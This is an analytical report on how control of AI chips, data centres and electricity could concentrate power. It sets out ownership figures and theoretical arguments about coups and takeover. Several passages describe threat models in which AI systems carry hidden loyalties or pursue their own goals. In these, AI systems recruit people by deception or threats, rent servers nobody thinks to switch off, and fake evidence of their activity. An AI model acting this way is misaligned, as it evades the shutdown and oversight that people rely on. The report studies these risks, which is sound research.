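# Concentration of power through control of AI data centres, energy and compute, and the people who carry out the instructions

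## What is being claimed, and the terms it uses

AI systems need specialised chips, data centres and a great deal of electricity, and a few companies and states control most of these resources. The claim is that a small group of people, or an AI system, could use control of these resources to gain much wider power over governments and economies. Gaining and keeping such power would also take physical work. According to the claim, people could do this work by following instructions for money, out of malice, or without knowing what the work is for.

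The claim means something different depending on whether people or AI systems would hold the power. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from a careers advice charity, deals with people holding it. No company today earns as much as 1% of world GDP, but many people expect the leading AI projects to be running millions of superintelligent systems within a decade, and whoever directs those systems would have a workforce that no company or government has had before. This could happen without the AI misbehaving. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, assumes that AI reliably does what its operators want, and argues that the operators would then need other people less and less.

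The other possible holder of this power is an AI system acting on goals its developers did not intend. This version requires the extra assumption that such a system exists and that nobody corrects it in time. The AI system would also start from a weaker legal position than a company, because it cannot own a building or sue a tenant.

### From the chip factory to the power line

The hardware that answers a chatbot question most likely began in a factory in Taiwan. TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, prints the processor's circuits onto silicon with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that feed data to the processor. TSMC then mounts the processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging, because ordinary packaging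 cannot move data between them fast enough. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, covers processors, memory and packaging in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design the leading American AI chips and buy the parts from other companies.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured the concentration of each step with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared market shares, scaled so that a single supplier with the whole market scores 10,000. US competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Cloud services score 1,410, high-bandwidth memory 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100, and extreme-ultraviolet lithography 10,000. Gallium, a metal used in tiny amounts in chips, scores 9,804 when the shares are those of countries, since China produces about 99% of it. The cloud figure is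 rougher than the others because it uses revenue as a stand-in for installed capacity, but it is clear enough that concentration rises from the finished service back towards the raw materials. The nearest things to monopolies are firms that do not run AI models. Each of these steps is a chokepoint, meaning that many depend on a supplier or site there that they cannot quickly replace.

Finished chips are installed in racks inside data centres. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* describes a data centre in Texas with eight buildings and an estimated 824 megawatts of power for the computing equipment alone. With cooling and other overheads included, it is roughly what the industry calls a gigawatt site (a gigawatt is a billion watts). Compute is the capacity to do arithmetic, and analysts commonly measure it against the H100, an Nvidia chip. They divide the number of basic operations a chip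 can perform per second by the H100's number, so one of Google's TPU v7 chips counts as roughly 2.3 H100-equivalents. Abilene's chips together have the capacity of about 1.02 million H100s.

Data centres use compute to train AI models and to run them. Training creates a model by running vast amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions improve. Running the model, called inference, uses those numbers to answer requests, and many copies can run at once. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) explains that training and inference place different demands on a site. Training connects thousands of chips so closely that they act as one machine, and an operator cannot easily move the job elsewhere. Inference runs around the clock, and an operator can copy it to several sites, preferably near the users. Losing a building could therefore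 stop a training run but might only slow down a chatbot.

Answering one chatbot prompt takes very little electricity. Google said the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates about 0.6 for a hundred-word message to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. At Google's figure, a gigawatt would cover about four billion prompts an hour. The strain on the electricity supply comes from data centres' total use. That use grew 17% in 2025, while all electricity demand grew 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Abilene has two substations and its own gas turbines. Elsewhere in the United States, a new power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, by Akimitsu's account, up from under two in 2008.

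The company behind a chatbot may not own the data centres or chips that run it. Cloud companies buy chips and rent out time on them. The largest owners of data centres, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, are called hyperscalers. Frontier labs, the developers of the most capable models, may own their compute or rent it; Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic have rented the vast majority of theirs. Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* also describes firms that lease out only a "powered shell", a building with electricity, to tenants who bring their own servers and sell the processing power.

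### Why compute is a lever

Data, algorithms and trained models are files, so anyone with a copy can make another and give it away without losing their own. Chips are physical objects, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case on that difference. A large cluster is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips and a lot of power. Suppliers can withhold chips from particular users. The capacity of chips is easy to measure and report, and very few firms can make them.

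Counting AI chips works, though with gaps. Epoch AI dated the completion of Abilene's buildings from satellite pictures of chillers and parked cars, along with regulatory filings and company statements. Stanford HAI, a university institute, estimates world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so Abilene's chips alone equal about 6% of that. Smuggled chips are harder to see, and a count of who owns chips doesn't show who rents them.

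The scarce part changes from year to year. Packaging limited production in late 2024 and early 2025, then memory did, and Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. Shortages like this raise prices, but Akimitsu argues that price is the lesser danger with the most concentrated inputs. For small changes, the percentage rise in a product's cost equals the percentage rise in the input's price multiplied by that input's share of the cost. If a metal makes up a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling the metal's price makes the chip cost about a tenth of one percent more. But the chip can't be made without the metal, so the supplier's power comes from being able to withhold it.

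Control over compute gives only limited control over AI. Sastry and colleagues note that better algorithms get more out of the same hardware, and that specialised models could be dangerous with little compute. If a chipmaker stops selling to a customer, the customer's existing chips keep running, whereas a cloud company can lock a tenant out at once. Reports of firms or states "controlling compute" seldom specify which kind of control is involved.

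### Owning, holding, using and operating

Cruzes separates legal sovereignty over AI infrastructure, meaning formal ownership and jurisdiction, from operational sovereignty, meaning the ability to see what the system is doing and act on it. That division is too coarse for this report's question, because a party can own the machines, physically hold them, have permission to use them, or operate them. In one recent deal, a different party had each of these four roles.

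The user is Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models. In June 2026 the investment firm Apollo and its partners announced $35 billion of financing for more than a gigawatt of compute. Apollo (2026) said the compute would go into sites based on Fluidstack, a company that rents out AI computing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces the contracts. AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this deal, borrows the money, buys racks of Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The buildings have separate owners and separate debts. At Lake Mariner, a former coal plant on Lake Ontario, project companies under the developer TeraWulf own the buildings and rent them to Fluidstack.

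| Kind of control | Who has it at Lake Mariner | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the hardware | AI XPV Platform | Leasing the racks out, or reclaiming them after a default |
| Physically holding it | TeraWulf's project companies, as owners of the buildings | Control over the site and its power supply |
| Operating it | Fluidstack | Installing, running and repairing the machines |
| Permission to use it | Anthropic | Choosing which models run and for whom |

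The link between these racks and Lake Mariner is a fairly safe inference. The Next Web's *Apollo and Blackstone shop a $36bn debt deal* (2026) names New York among the four states where the leased chips will go. Lake Mariner is in New York, and Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* lists Anthropic as the likely user of Fluidstack's buildings there.

The rows also overlap. Fluidstack, as the tenant, is inside the building too. TeraWulf (2026) describes itself as an "owner, developer and operator", presumably of the buildings and their power. Epoch AI lists Fluidstack as the owner on its page about the site, but names TeraWulf's companies as the owners of the buildings in its article on the financing. Control can also shift without anyone touching a machine. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which guarantees most of the debt on the racks, can take over the lease or arrange a sale. If Fluidstack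 stops paying its rent, Google can step into its place. The whole arrangement is subject to American law, so the government could override any of the four.

The two possible holders of power would start with different kinds of control. A company's leadership can buy all four kinds, as some firms have. An AI system that runs on the racks is already close to having use of them, and it might gain control of their operation if people gave it the credentials or it stole them. People would keep ownership and possession of the building and could still cut the power.

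### Power to deny and power to direct

Control of data centres, energy and compute is at most a means to power in the ordinary political sense, which concerns relations between parties. The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". Stead and Hobbs (2026), in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt this to an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including when others resist.

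Stead and Hobbs then set three conditions for the extreme case. First, AI must enable a single actor or a small group to acquire great economic, political or military power, or great power over what people believe. Second, the actor or group must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people. Third, the result must become entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A lasting dictatorship that did not gain its power through AI fails the first condition, a chip monopoly that only overcharges its customers fails the second, and a coup that collapses within a year fails the third.

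Stead and Hobbs list unequal access to hardware as one route to power. They also argue that an actor holding compute on which governments and industries depend might use it to dictate terms. They write of AI enabling some actor, which fits human holders of power better than an AI system. An AI system with its own goals would be both the means and the actor, and the majority it disempowered might well include the people who built it.

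"Dictate terms" covers both the power to deny, which means refusing a sale, ending a lease or switching off a service, and the power to direct, which means getting others to do what one wants. Control of compute most directly gives the power to deny. That is enough for a state that only wants to keep a rival from having a certain model, but not for anyone who wants obedience.

Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that a large state could draw smaller partners into trade and then exploit their dependence. In 2019 Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described how states with authority over the hubs of global networks can cut adversaries off (the chokepoint effect) or watch what passes through (the panopticon effect). Akimitsu applies both ideas to the AI supply chain. Surveillance is easy to overlook in that supply chain, but an operator of other people's compute may be well placed to carry it out.

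A threat to cut off a service produces obedience only if the target needs the service badly enough that losing it is worse than complying, cannot replace it in time, and believes that complying will keep the supply going. The supplier must also be able to bear the lost income and any retaliation. If any of these conditions fails, the supplier can still do harm without getting what it asked for. Once the supplier carries out the threat, it can no longer use it to bargain, and every other customer has a reason to look elsewhere. When China banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024, the price outside China rose sharply, but that does not show whether China won any concession. The claim about AI infrastructure likewise depends on whether denying access would win concessions, as well as do harm.

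### The people who do the physical work

Building and running a data centre takes people to clear the land, wire the substation, sign the lease and replace failed parts. Stead and Hobbs count this dependence on people as one of the old checks on power, because rulers and companies have needed people's labour and cooperation, and people could bargain with it. Automation could remove the check. Until it does, anyone seeking power has to find human intermediaries, people who do physical or legal work on instructions that arrive digitally.

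The people who carry out the instructions have different motives and are unreliable in different ways. Most would work for pay, and would stop when the money stopped or the job began to look too risky. Others would act out of malice or because they shared the aim. They need little or no payment and are hard to deter, but there may be few of them, and they have their own ideas about what to do. A deceived person believes the task is innocent, and so has no reason to refuse it until something reveals its purpose. A person under threat will cooperate only while the threat is believable and going to the police seems worse than complying.

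Real cases will often be mixtures. A courier might be both paid and deceived, and the pay may keep the courier from asking questions. So it helps to record separately whether the person knew what the task was for. Someone who does not know is an unknowing intermediary. Criminal law has an older term, the innocent agent, for a person whom someone else uses to commit a crime without that person's knowledge.

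The size of the task matters as much as the motive. Abilene's first building took about sixteen months from land clearing to operation, and such work needs many skilled people who turn up every day and coordinate with one another. Fear or trickery seems unlikely to hold a workforce like that together for so long, so most of the workers would have to be motivated by pay, and paid workers on a public building site can talk, strike or quit. Damaging a substation, by contrast, might take one person one evening. Recruiting intermediaries online is therefore a more plausible way to deny others the use of infrastructure than to build and run it oneself.

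## The theoretical arguments and their premises

The claim that control of compute could grow into much wider power has five premises:

1. A few parties hold the chips, the data centres and the power supply.
2. Other firms, governments and individuals depend on these resources and cannot quickly switch to another supplier.
3. The holder can turn that dependence into compliance.
4. Hired people, deceived people, willing people or machines can do the physical work that remains.
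5. States, rivals and workers fail to stop the holder in time.

An argument that needs all five premises is weaker than its weakest premise. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would give all five together about a 33% chance. At 50% each, the chance falls to about 3%. Nobody can defend exact probabilities here, but because they multiply, it is worth checking whether an argument needs every premise. Four published versions each do without at least one, usually because they assume more capable AI.

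### When someone is trying to take over

In an AI-enabled coup, a few people rely on advanced AI to seize power illegitimately. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research nonprofit Forethought, argues that sufficiently advanced AI would remove a plotter's need for human supporters, including soldiers.

The report names three risk factors. A leader could replace staff or soldiers with AI systems that obey that leader alone. The head of an AI company could have its systems build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of AI, which would pass it on to the one after, until a compromised system ended up in the army. A few people could keep exclusive access to AI that is far better than any human at weapons design, hacking and strategy. These factors reinforce one another, since exclusive access to the best AI would make it easier to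 plant a loyalty that nobody else can detect.

These arguments assume AI well beyond what existed in 2025, including robots that can replace soldiers. Forethought describes four ways such AI could be used to take a country by force. Military AI might obey the head of state over the law, a developer might secretly control it, an attacker might hack it, or a group might rapidly build its own robot army. Only the last works if the state has not already given autonomous weapons to its own forces, and it is also where control of factories, energy and compute would matter most. The plotters would not need the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when nobody else intervened.

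In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky assumes that AI systems would seek power themselves and asks whether they could defeat humanity with only human-level abilities. He thinks they could, based on a calculation about compute. Training a model takes far more compute than running it, so a developer that has just finished training can use the same hardware to run many copies. If training takes T units of compute and one copy uses c units a year, the developer can run T/c copies for a year.

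Karnofsky uses estimates for a human-level system trained around 2036 and gets several hundred million copies, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The result depends on the estimate of how much compute each copy needs. If each needed a hundred times more, there would be a few million copies, closer to the workforce of one enormous company than to a rival population. Still, the calculation explains why people who expect human-level AI care so much about who owns chips.

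### When nobody is

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AI with oil. States that live mostly on income from a natural resource have less reason to educate their citizens or keep them healthy, because they don't need to tax them. Drago and Laine expect the same of firms and governments that earn their money from AI. People might still earn wages for manual work until robots improve. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the average government's revenue in 2022 among members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, whereas oil provides about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If company taxes in rich countries approached the Saudi share, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had set in.

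The record of oil states is more mixed than the analogy suggests, and Drago and Laine themselves report some cases that don't fit it. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made the comparison, argue that a credible threat of revolt pushes some oil-rich rulers to build welfare states. Drago and Laine reply that rulers with AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones would have little to fear from a revolt.

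In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find that a ruler facing a revolutionary threat may either suppress the freedoms that help people organise or win people over with better public services. The choice depends partly on where the government's revenue comes from. The intelligence curse therefore requires the source of revenue and the public's ability to threaten the ruler to change at once.

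Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without people. American workers have received about 60% of GDP for more than a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, firms that keep human staff lose business to firms that don't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. The argument does not assume that anyone hoards money.

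The usual remedies could then weaken one another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind, including Kulveit and colleagues', assume that AI progress continues without interruption. The objection has some force. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require a sudden jump in AI's abilities, but it does require progress to continue until machines can replace people in nearly every role. Otherwise, workers would keep some bargaining power. An interruption could begin, for example, at the chokepoints in the chip supply chain.

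| Argument | Who ends up with power | What it relies on most | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | A leader or a small group | Few AI projects; machines that replace supporters | Customers' dependence, because force does the work |
| Cold Takes | AI systems acting together | Human allies at first, machines later | A large initial share of the world's compute |
| Drago and Laine | Firms and states that own AI and physical resources | Concentrated ownership; machines that replace workers | Anyone giving orders under threat |
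| Kulveit and colleagues | Perhaps no person at all | Machines that replace people; failure to coordinate | A single holder, or a plan |

### Many owners and many users

Forethought's evidence for concentration is about AI developers. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Forethought expects fewer competitors as training costs rise, automated research lets the leader pull ahead, and governments merge projects for security. In Drago and Laine's account, control is shared more widely, among the labs, their home states and the companies that supply raw materials, chips, robots and electricity. This group is still small, but its members could block one another.

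Drago and Laine also borrow a comparison from work by McInnes and colleagues on ancient armies. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite in chariots could fight with it, and that elite dominated. Iron could arm whole infantry armies, so power spread out. Whether compute will be more like bronze or iron depends partly on how cheaply people can run capable models.

The balance-of-power objection is that if many companies, governments and ordinary users have capable AI, they can keep each other in check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would help maintain such a balance.

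Karnofsky replies that the balance holds only if AI systems side with their users. If they share goals that differ from humans' and coordinate with each other, the outcome depends on how their total number and resources compare with those of humans. This reply answers the objection for a takeover by AI, but not for one by a chief executive whose AI follows instructions.

In the case of human power holders, Forethought replies that companies use their models internally for months before releasing them, and will probably never release the ones that are best at hacking or designing weapons. If AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in ability. The strength of this reply depends on how likely that acceleration is. Drago and Laine expect slower progress and several competing AI powers, but their argument still holds because each power would have the same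 reason to stop investing in workers. A balance of power among owners protects them from each other but does much less to protect people who own nothing. Even a free model needs chips to run on, so wide access to models spreads the use of AI more than it spreads control of the hardware.

### Getting obedience out of dependence

None of the four arguments depends on a holder of compute threatening to cut off customers who disobey, though Stead and Hobbs raise that possibility. Drago and Laine, for example, expect AI labs to become a layer beneath the whole economy and collect a fee from almost everything that happens above it. That income would not automatically make people obey the labs.

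Kulveit and colleagues describe a more ordinary way to turn money into influence. The tobacco industry spent decades using its wealth to shape government policy and public attitudes, and AI companies already have a reason to lobby against regulation that would cut their profits. This method requires no threat, so it avoids the trouble a supplier faces after carrying one out. It is also slower, which gives courts, newspapers and rival lobbies time to respond.

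One objection to premise 3, that dependence yields compliance, is that the supplier is dependent too. A cloud company needs its customers' payments, and its buildings stand on land where some government controls the police. Forethought's scenarios avoid this problem when the head of state seizes power, because the same person then controls both the police and the AI. A private company that defied its own government would have to defeat it by force, and most companies would lose within a day. A company whose AI already ran the government's weapons would be an exception, but it would no longer be relying on the threat to cut off service.

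### How many people the holder must keep loyal

Selectorate theory, a model of how rulers stay in office, can help examine Forethought's claim that AI removes the need for human supporters. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) defines the selectorate, of size S, as the people with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition, of size W, as the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power.

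In their example, the leader has $1,000. Spending it on something that benefits everyone is worth $20 to each person. If the leader needs 10 supporters, each can have $100 in private favours and will prefer that. If the leader needs 100, each can have only $10 and will prefer the public benefit. In general, the leader does better with private favours when the budget R divided by the coalition size W is more than the public benefit is worth to one person, which here means a coalition of fewer than 50.

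Now suppose the budget (R) is $1 billion, the selectorate (S) has 10,000 people, and automation cuts the coalition (W) from 1,000 people to 100. An equal split would rise from $1 million to $10 million each, but the leader doesn't have to split it all. A supporter who defects to a challenger has a W/S chance of keeping a place in the next coalition, which falls from 10% to 1%. In a simplified version that leaves out anything the challenger pays up front, the defector can expect W/S times R/W, which is R/S, or $100,000 in both cases. The leader has to offer each supporter slightly more than that.

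| | 1,000 supporters | 100 supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share of the budget | $1 million | $10 million |
| Chance of a place in the next coalition | 10% | 1% |
| Payment needed to keep each supporter | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Total cost of loyalty | $100 million | $10 million |
| Left for the leader | $900 million | $990 million |

If a leader keeps only a tenth as many supporters and pays each the same as before, the total bill falls by nine-tenths. Up-front payments make a small coalition harder to keep, because a challenger with the same budget could promise each of 100 defectors as much as $10 million immediately. A small coalition is therefore cheap to keep only if its members doubt that a rival could take power and pay them.

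Arena and Nicoletti show that the theory's core assumptions do not clearly predict that leaders with large coalitions will rely on public goods to stay in office. Such leaders may, however, provide more club goods, which are benefits that a group shares and can deny to outsiders. Arena and Nicoletti still think coalition size matters. Automation could therefore leave a ruler with fewer people to satisfy without necessarily making government worse for everybody else.

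The coalition would probably not shrink to zero. Anyone who can alter the AI's instructions, cut its power or stop the supply of replacement chips can bring the ruler down, so the ruler needs their support. A ruler who replaced every soldier with a machine would still depend on whoever made and maintained the machines. That dependence would end only with self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and machinery that could maintain and copy themselves without human labour.

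People hired for a single task are a harder case. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) gives two conditions for being a coalition member. The leader would fall if such members defected and nobody could quickly replace them, and the members share in private benefits that other people don't get. A courier who takes one parcel for a fee meets neither condition, because another courier could do the job and a fee is not a share of those benefits. The theory is about people choosing between rulers, and a deceived courier isn't making that choice.

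Hired people can still belong to the winning coalition if nobody can replace them. The 2001 article counts the Force Publique, the armed force King Leopold II of Belgium used to exploit the Congo, as his winning coalition there. The few technicians who can repair a particular chipmaking machine might qualify for the same reason. Membership depends much more on how long it would take to replace someone than on how they are paid.

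If most of the remaining work could go to replaceable strangers, the holder could satisfy premise 4 cheaply, paying the going rate for each job and owing nobody loyalty. But selectorate theory only covers supporters who desert to a rival, and a hired stranger can go to the police. The need for secrecy therefore limits how much work strangers can do, even if the holder has enough money to pay them. If, for illustration, each person independently had a 1% chance of reporting the job, the chance that nobody reports it would be about 90% with 10 people, 37% with 100 and close to zero with 1,000. Deceiving people lowers the chance that any one of them reports, but one discovery could alert all of them at once.

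### Whether anyone stops it

Concentrating computing power helps a human who controls it, but would make a hostile AI system easier to switch off, because most of its copies would be running at a few well-known sites. Karnofsky accepts that this makes a takeover harder. He argues that the AI systems would first acquire servers that nobody thinks to switch off. They could recruit people through deception, threats or promises of good treatment later, show them how to make money, and ask them to rent servers and buy property. The property would officially belong to humans, so the authorities might not notice. AI systems might also stay on a company's own servers and fake the evidence of what they were doing there.

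In this reply, AI systems use human intermediaries to get around the off switch, which works only if a modest site can hold a great many copies. That depends again on c, the compute each copy needs. AI systems that needed several sites the size of Abilene could not stay hidden for long, but hiding would be much easier if a warehouse were enough. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doesn't think they would be conclusive, since people in revolutions quickly start fighting once they see a chance of winning.

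Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They cite resistance to self-driving cars, even though the cars are safer than human drivers. They also see a growing gap between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced in their tests. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier form of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), which argued that the spread of AI through society would lag decades behind its invention.

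If they are right, machines will take longer to replace soldiers and officials, and everyone else will have longer to react. Kulveit and colleagues reply that competition punishes whoever holds back, since a state that relies on people for defence could fall behind one that relies on AI. Drago and Laine partly agree with the objection. They list regulation, unions and sceptical managers as things that could slow automation, and expect robotics to delay it in the physical economy.

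Slow institutional change weakens the gradual disempowerment argument most, because it depends on nearly every institution automating. It weakens the coup argument less, because a coup requires only one institution to automate, and Forethought worries that a war scare could push an army to deploy badly tested systems. It hardly weakens the argument about AI systems recruiting strangers online, which doesn't require any institution to change first.

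Rival states might act before any one state gained sole control of superintelligent AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, describes a deterrent called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state seemed close to sole control, its rivals would sabotage the project, at first with cyberattacks on its training runs and possibly later with strikes on its data centres. The paper argues that no state would try if it expected this response. The deterrent works only if rivals notice the project in time, can damage it, and seem willing to do so. Large, concentrated sites are easier to notice and damage. But satellites could not detect better algorithms, and Forethought pointed out in 2025 that companies had no duty to disclose what their internal models could do.

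Sabotage between states also does little to protect citizens from a leader who is seizing power in their own country. Forethought relies on domestic rules for that, such as requiring armies to buy AI from several suppliers and preventing any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup. It accepts that a leader gaining power could try to repeal such rules, but thinks some protections would be hard for one person to remove, such as contract terms that suppliers enforce in the software.

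## Measurements of who owns AI chips, data centres and their electricity

Public data can test the first two premises, which are that a few parties hold the chips, buildings and power supply, and that everyone else would struggle to switch suppliers. The figures on chips are fairly good. For electricity, the total amount matters less than the laws and contracts that determine who may connect a site, who owns the power plant that supplies it and who may turn it off.

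### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter. Its lead comes from designing its own chips, called TPUs, which account for almost 4 million of its roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) lists just under 3.5 million H100-equivalents for Microsoft, about 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world total, roughly as much as Oracle.

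American companies also build data centres abroad, so ownership does not show where the computing power is located. According to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026), almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. All the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe combined appear to have less computing power than one Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no publicly known large site in operation. A bank in Milan or Seoul that uses a leading AI model therefore probably depends on machines in another country.

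These shares are already old. Epoch AI left out the first quarter of 2026 because its figures were not final, and the stock of chips has grown enormously since. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, calculates that it has multiplied by about 3.3 a year since 2022. In July 2026 more than 60 very large sites, open or under construction, had a capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents, according to Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*. Liang gives that as 27% of the world's deployed AI compute, which implies a total of about 44 million. Chipmakers had sold only about 20 million by the end of 2025. (Stanford HAI's figure for the same date is lower, 17.1 million.)

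Liang's figures also bear on Karnofsky's worry about AI systems that hide. If the sixty-odd largest known sites hold 27% of the compute, the other 73% is in smaller buildings or uncatalogued ones, so a search for a hidden system would have to cover many places.

### How Epoch AI makes its estimate

Nvidia doesn't publish how many chips each customer buys, so Epoch AI estimates this from Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia tells investors roughly what share of its data-centre revenue comes from the largest cloud companies, which has been about half in most recent quarters. Epoch AI divides that revenue among the companies using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. After this check, it raised Meta's share for 2025 from about 11% to about 13%, because at 11% Meta would have been spending a shrinking part of its capital spending on Nvidia chips during an AI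 boom.

Big buyers pay less per chip, so their share of chips is larger than their share of chip revenue. If hyperscalers buy a fraction h of all chips at a discount d from the price others pay, they get (1 − hd)/(1 − d) times as many chips per dollar as the market average. For example, if h is one half and d is 10%, they get about 6% more.

The owners of other chips are easier to identify. Epoch AI assigns Google's TPUs to Google, Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon, and Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group. It bases its figure for xAI, an AI company now part of SpaceX, on the capacity of xAI's two data centres in Memphis.

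The weak points are mostly in what the method leaves out:

- Epoch AI cannot say who owns roughly a quarter of Nvidia's chips. Many probably belong to dozens of small cloud companies, some with government backing outside the United States.
- Smugglers took somewhere between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, which the 5% figure leaves out. Adding them would raise the Chinese share to somewhere between 6.5% and 13%.
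- Chinese companies also rent capacity abroad, and that counts as the landlord's.
- The unit reflects each chip's peak speed on paper, so it misses differences in memory and software.

Epoch AI also defines ownership loosely, assigning chips to companies without legal criteria, and warns that outside investors may own part of the equipment or hold it as security for a loan. Deciding who counts as the owner can be awkward. For example, the legal owner of the racks that AI XPV Platform leases to Anthropic is a company that exists only to hold them.

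An earlier Epoch AI release put the five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. So a revision to the method changed the estimate by four or five points, more than half the rise over two years. The level is therefore more certain than the size of the rise, although both versions show a rise. The trend since then is unclear. Nvidia said that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter that ended in January 2026. But the five hyperscalers then spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, more than double the year-earlier figure, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026).

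### Who uses them

Chip ownership is a poor guide to who builds the most capable models, because OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use, while Google and Meta use many of theirs to recommend videos and choose advertisements. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates chip use by five frontier labs at the end of 2025.

| Lab | H100-equivalents used | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
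|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta, with some rented |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

The table's figures for the five labs add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) compares such figures with the number of chips running, which is lower than the number made because a chip takes weeks or months to get from the factory into service. If that delay is one quarter, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, and the five labs' share was 38%. If it is two quarters, 12 million were running and their share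 was 51%. OpenAI's share was between 11% and 15%. Epoch AI concludes that the five labs probably used less than half of the running compute, which is right unless installation was as slow as the longer delay assumes.

The quality of the evidence varies by lab. OpenAI disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity, and Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips using the power each server draws. A second method, based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services, gave a close result of 1.64 million chips. The figure for Anthropic starts from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI has an interest in making a rival look small. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows for a wider error in that figure.

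The labs' share could rise quickly. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's tripled. If two labs started with a fifth of the world's compute and kept growing fourfold a year while the world total tripled, their share after t years would be 20% × (4/3)^t, or about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration and doubts that such growth can continue without AI transforming the economy, since spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year.

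Renting makes the labs dependent on their suppliers. Amazon's New Carlisle campus held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Anthropic is presumably its only or main user. That is about 40% of all the compute Anthropic was using, all on one supplier's chips. If Amazon had closed the campus to Anthropic, the lab would have lost that capacity in a day.

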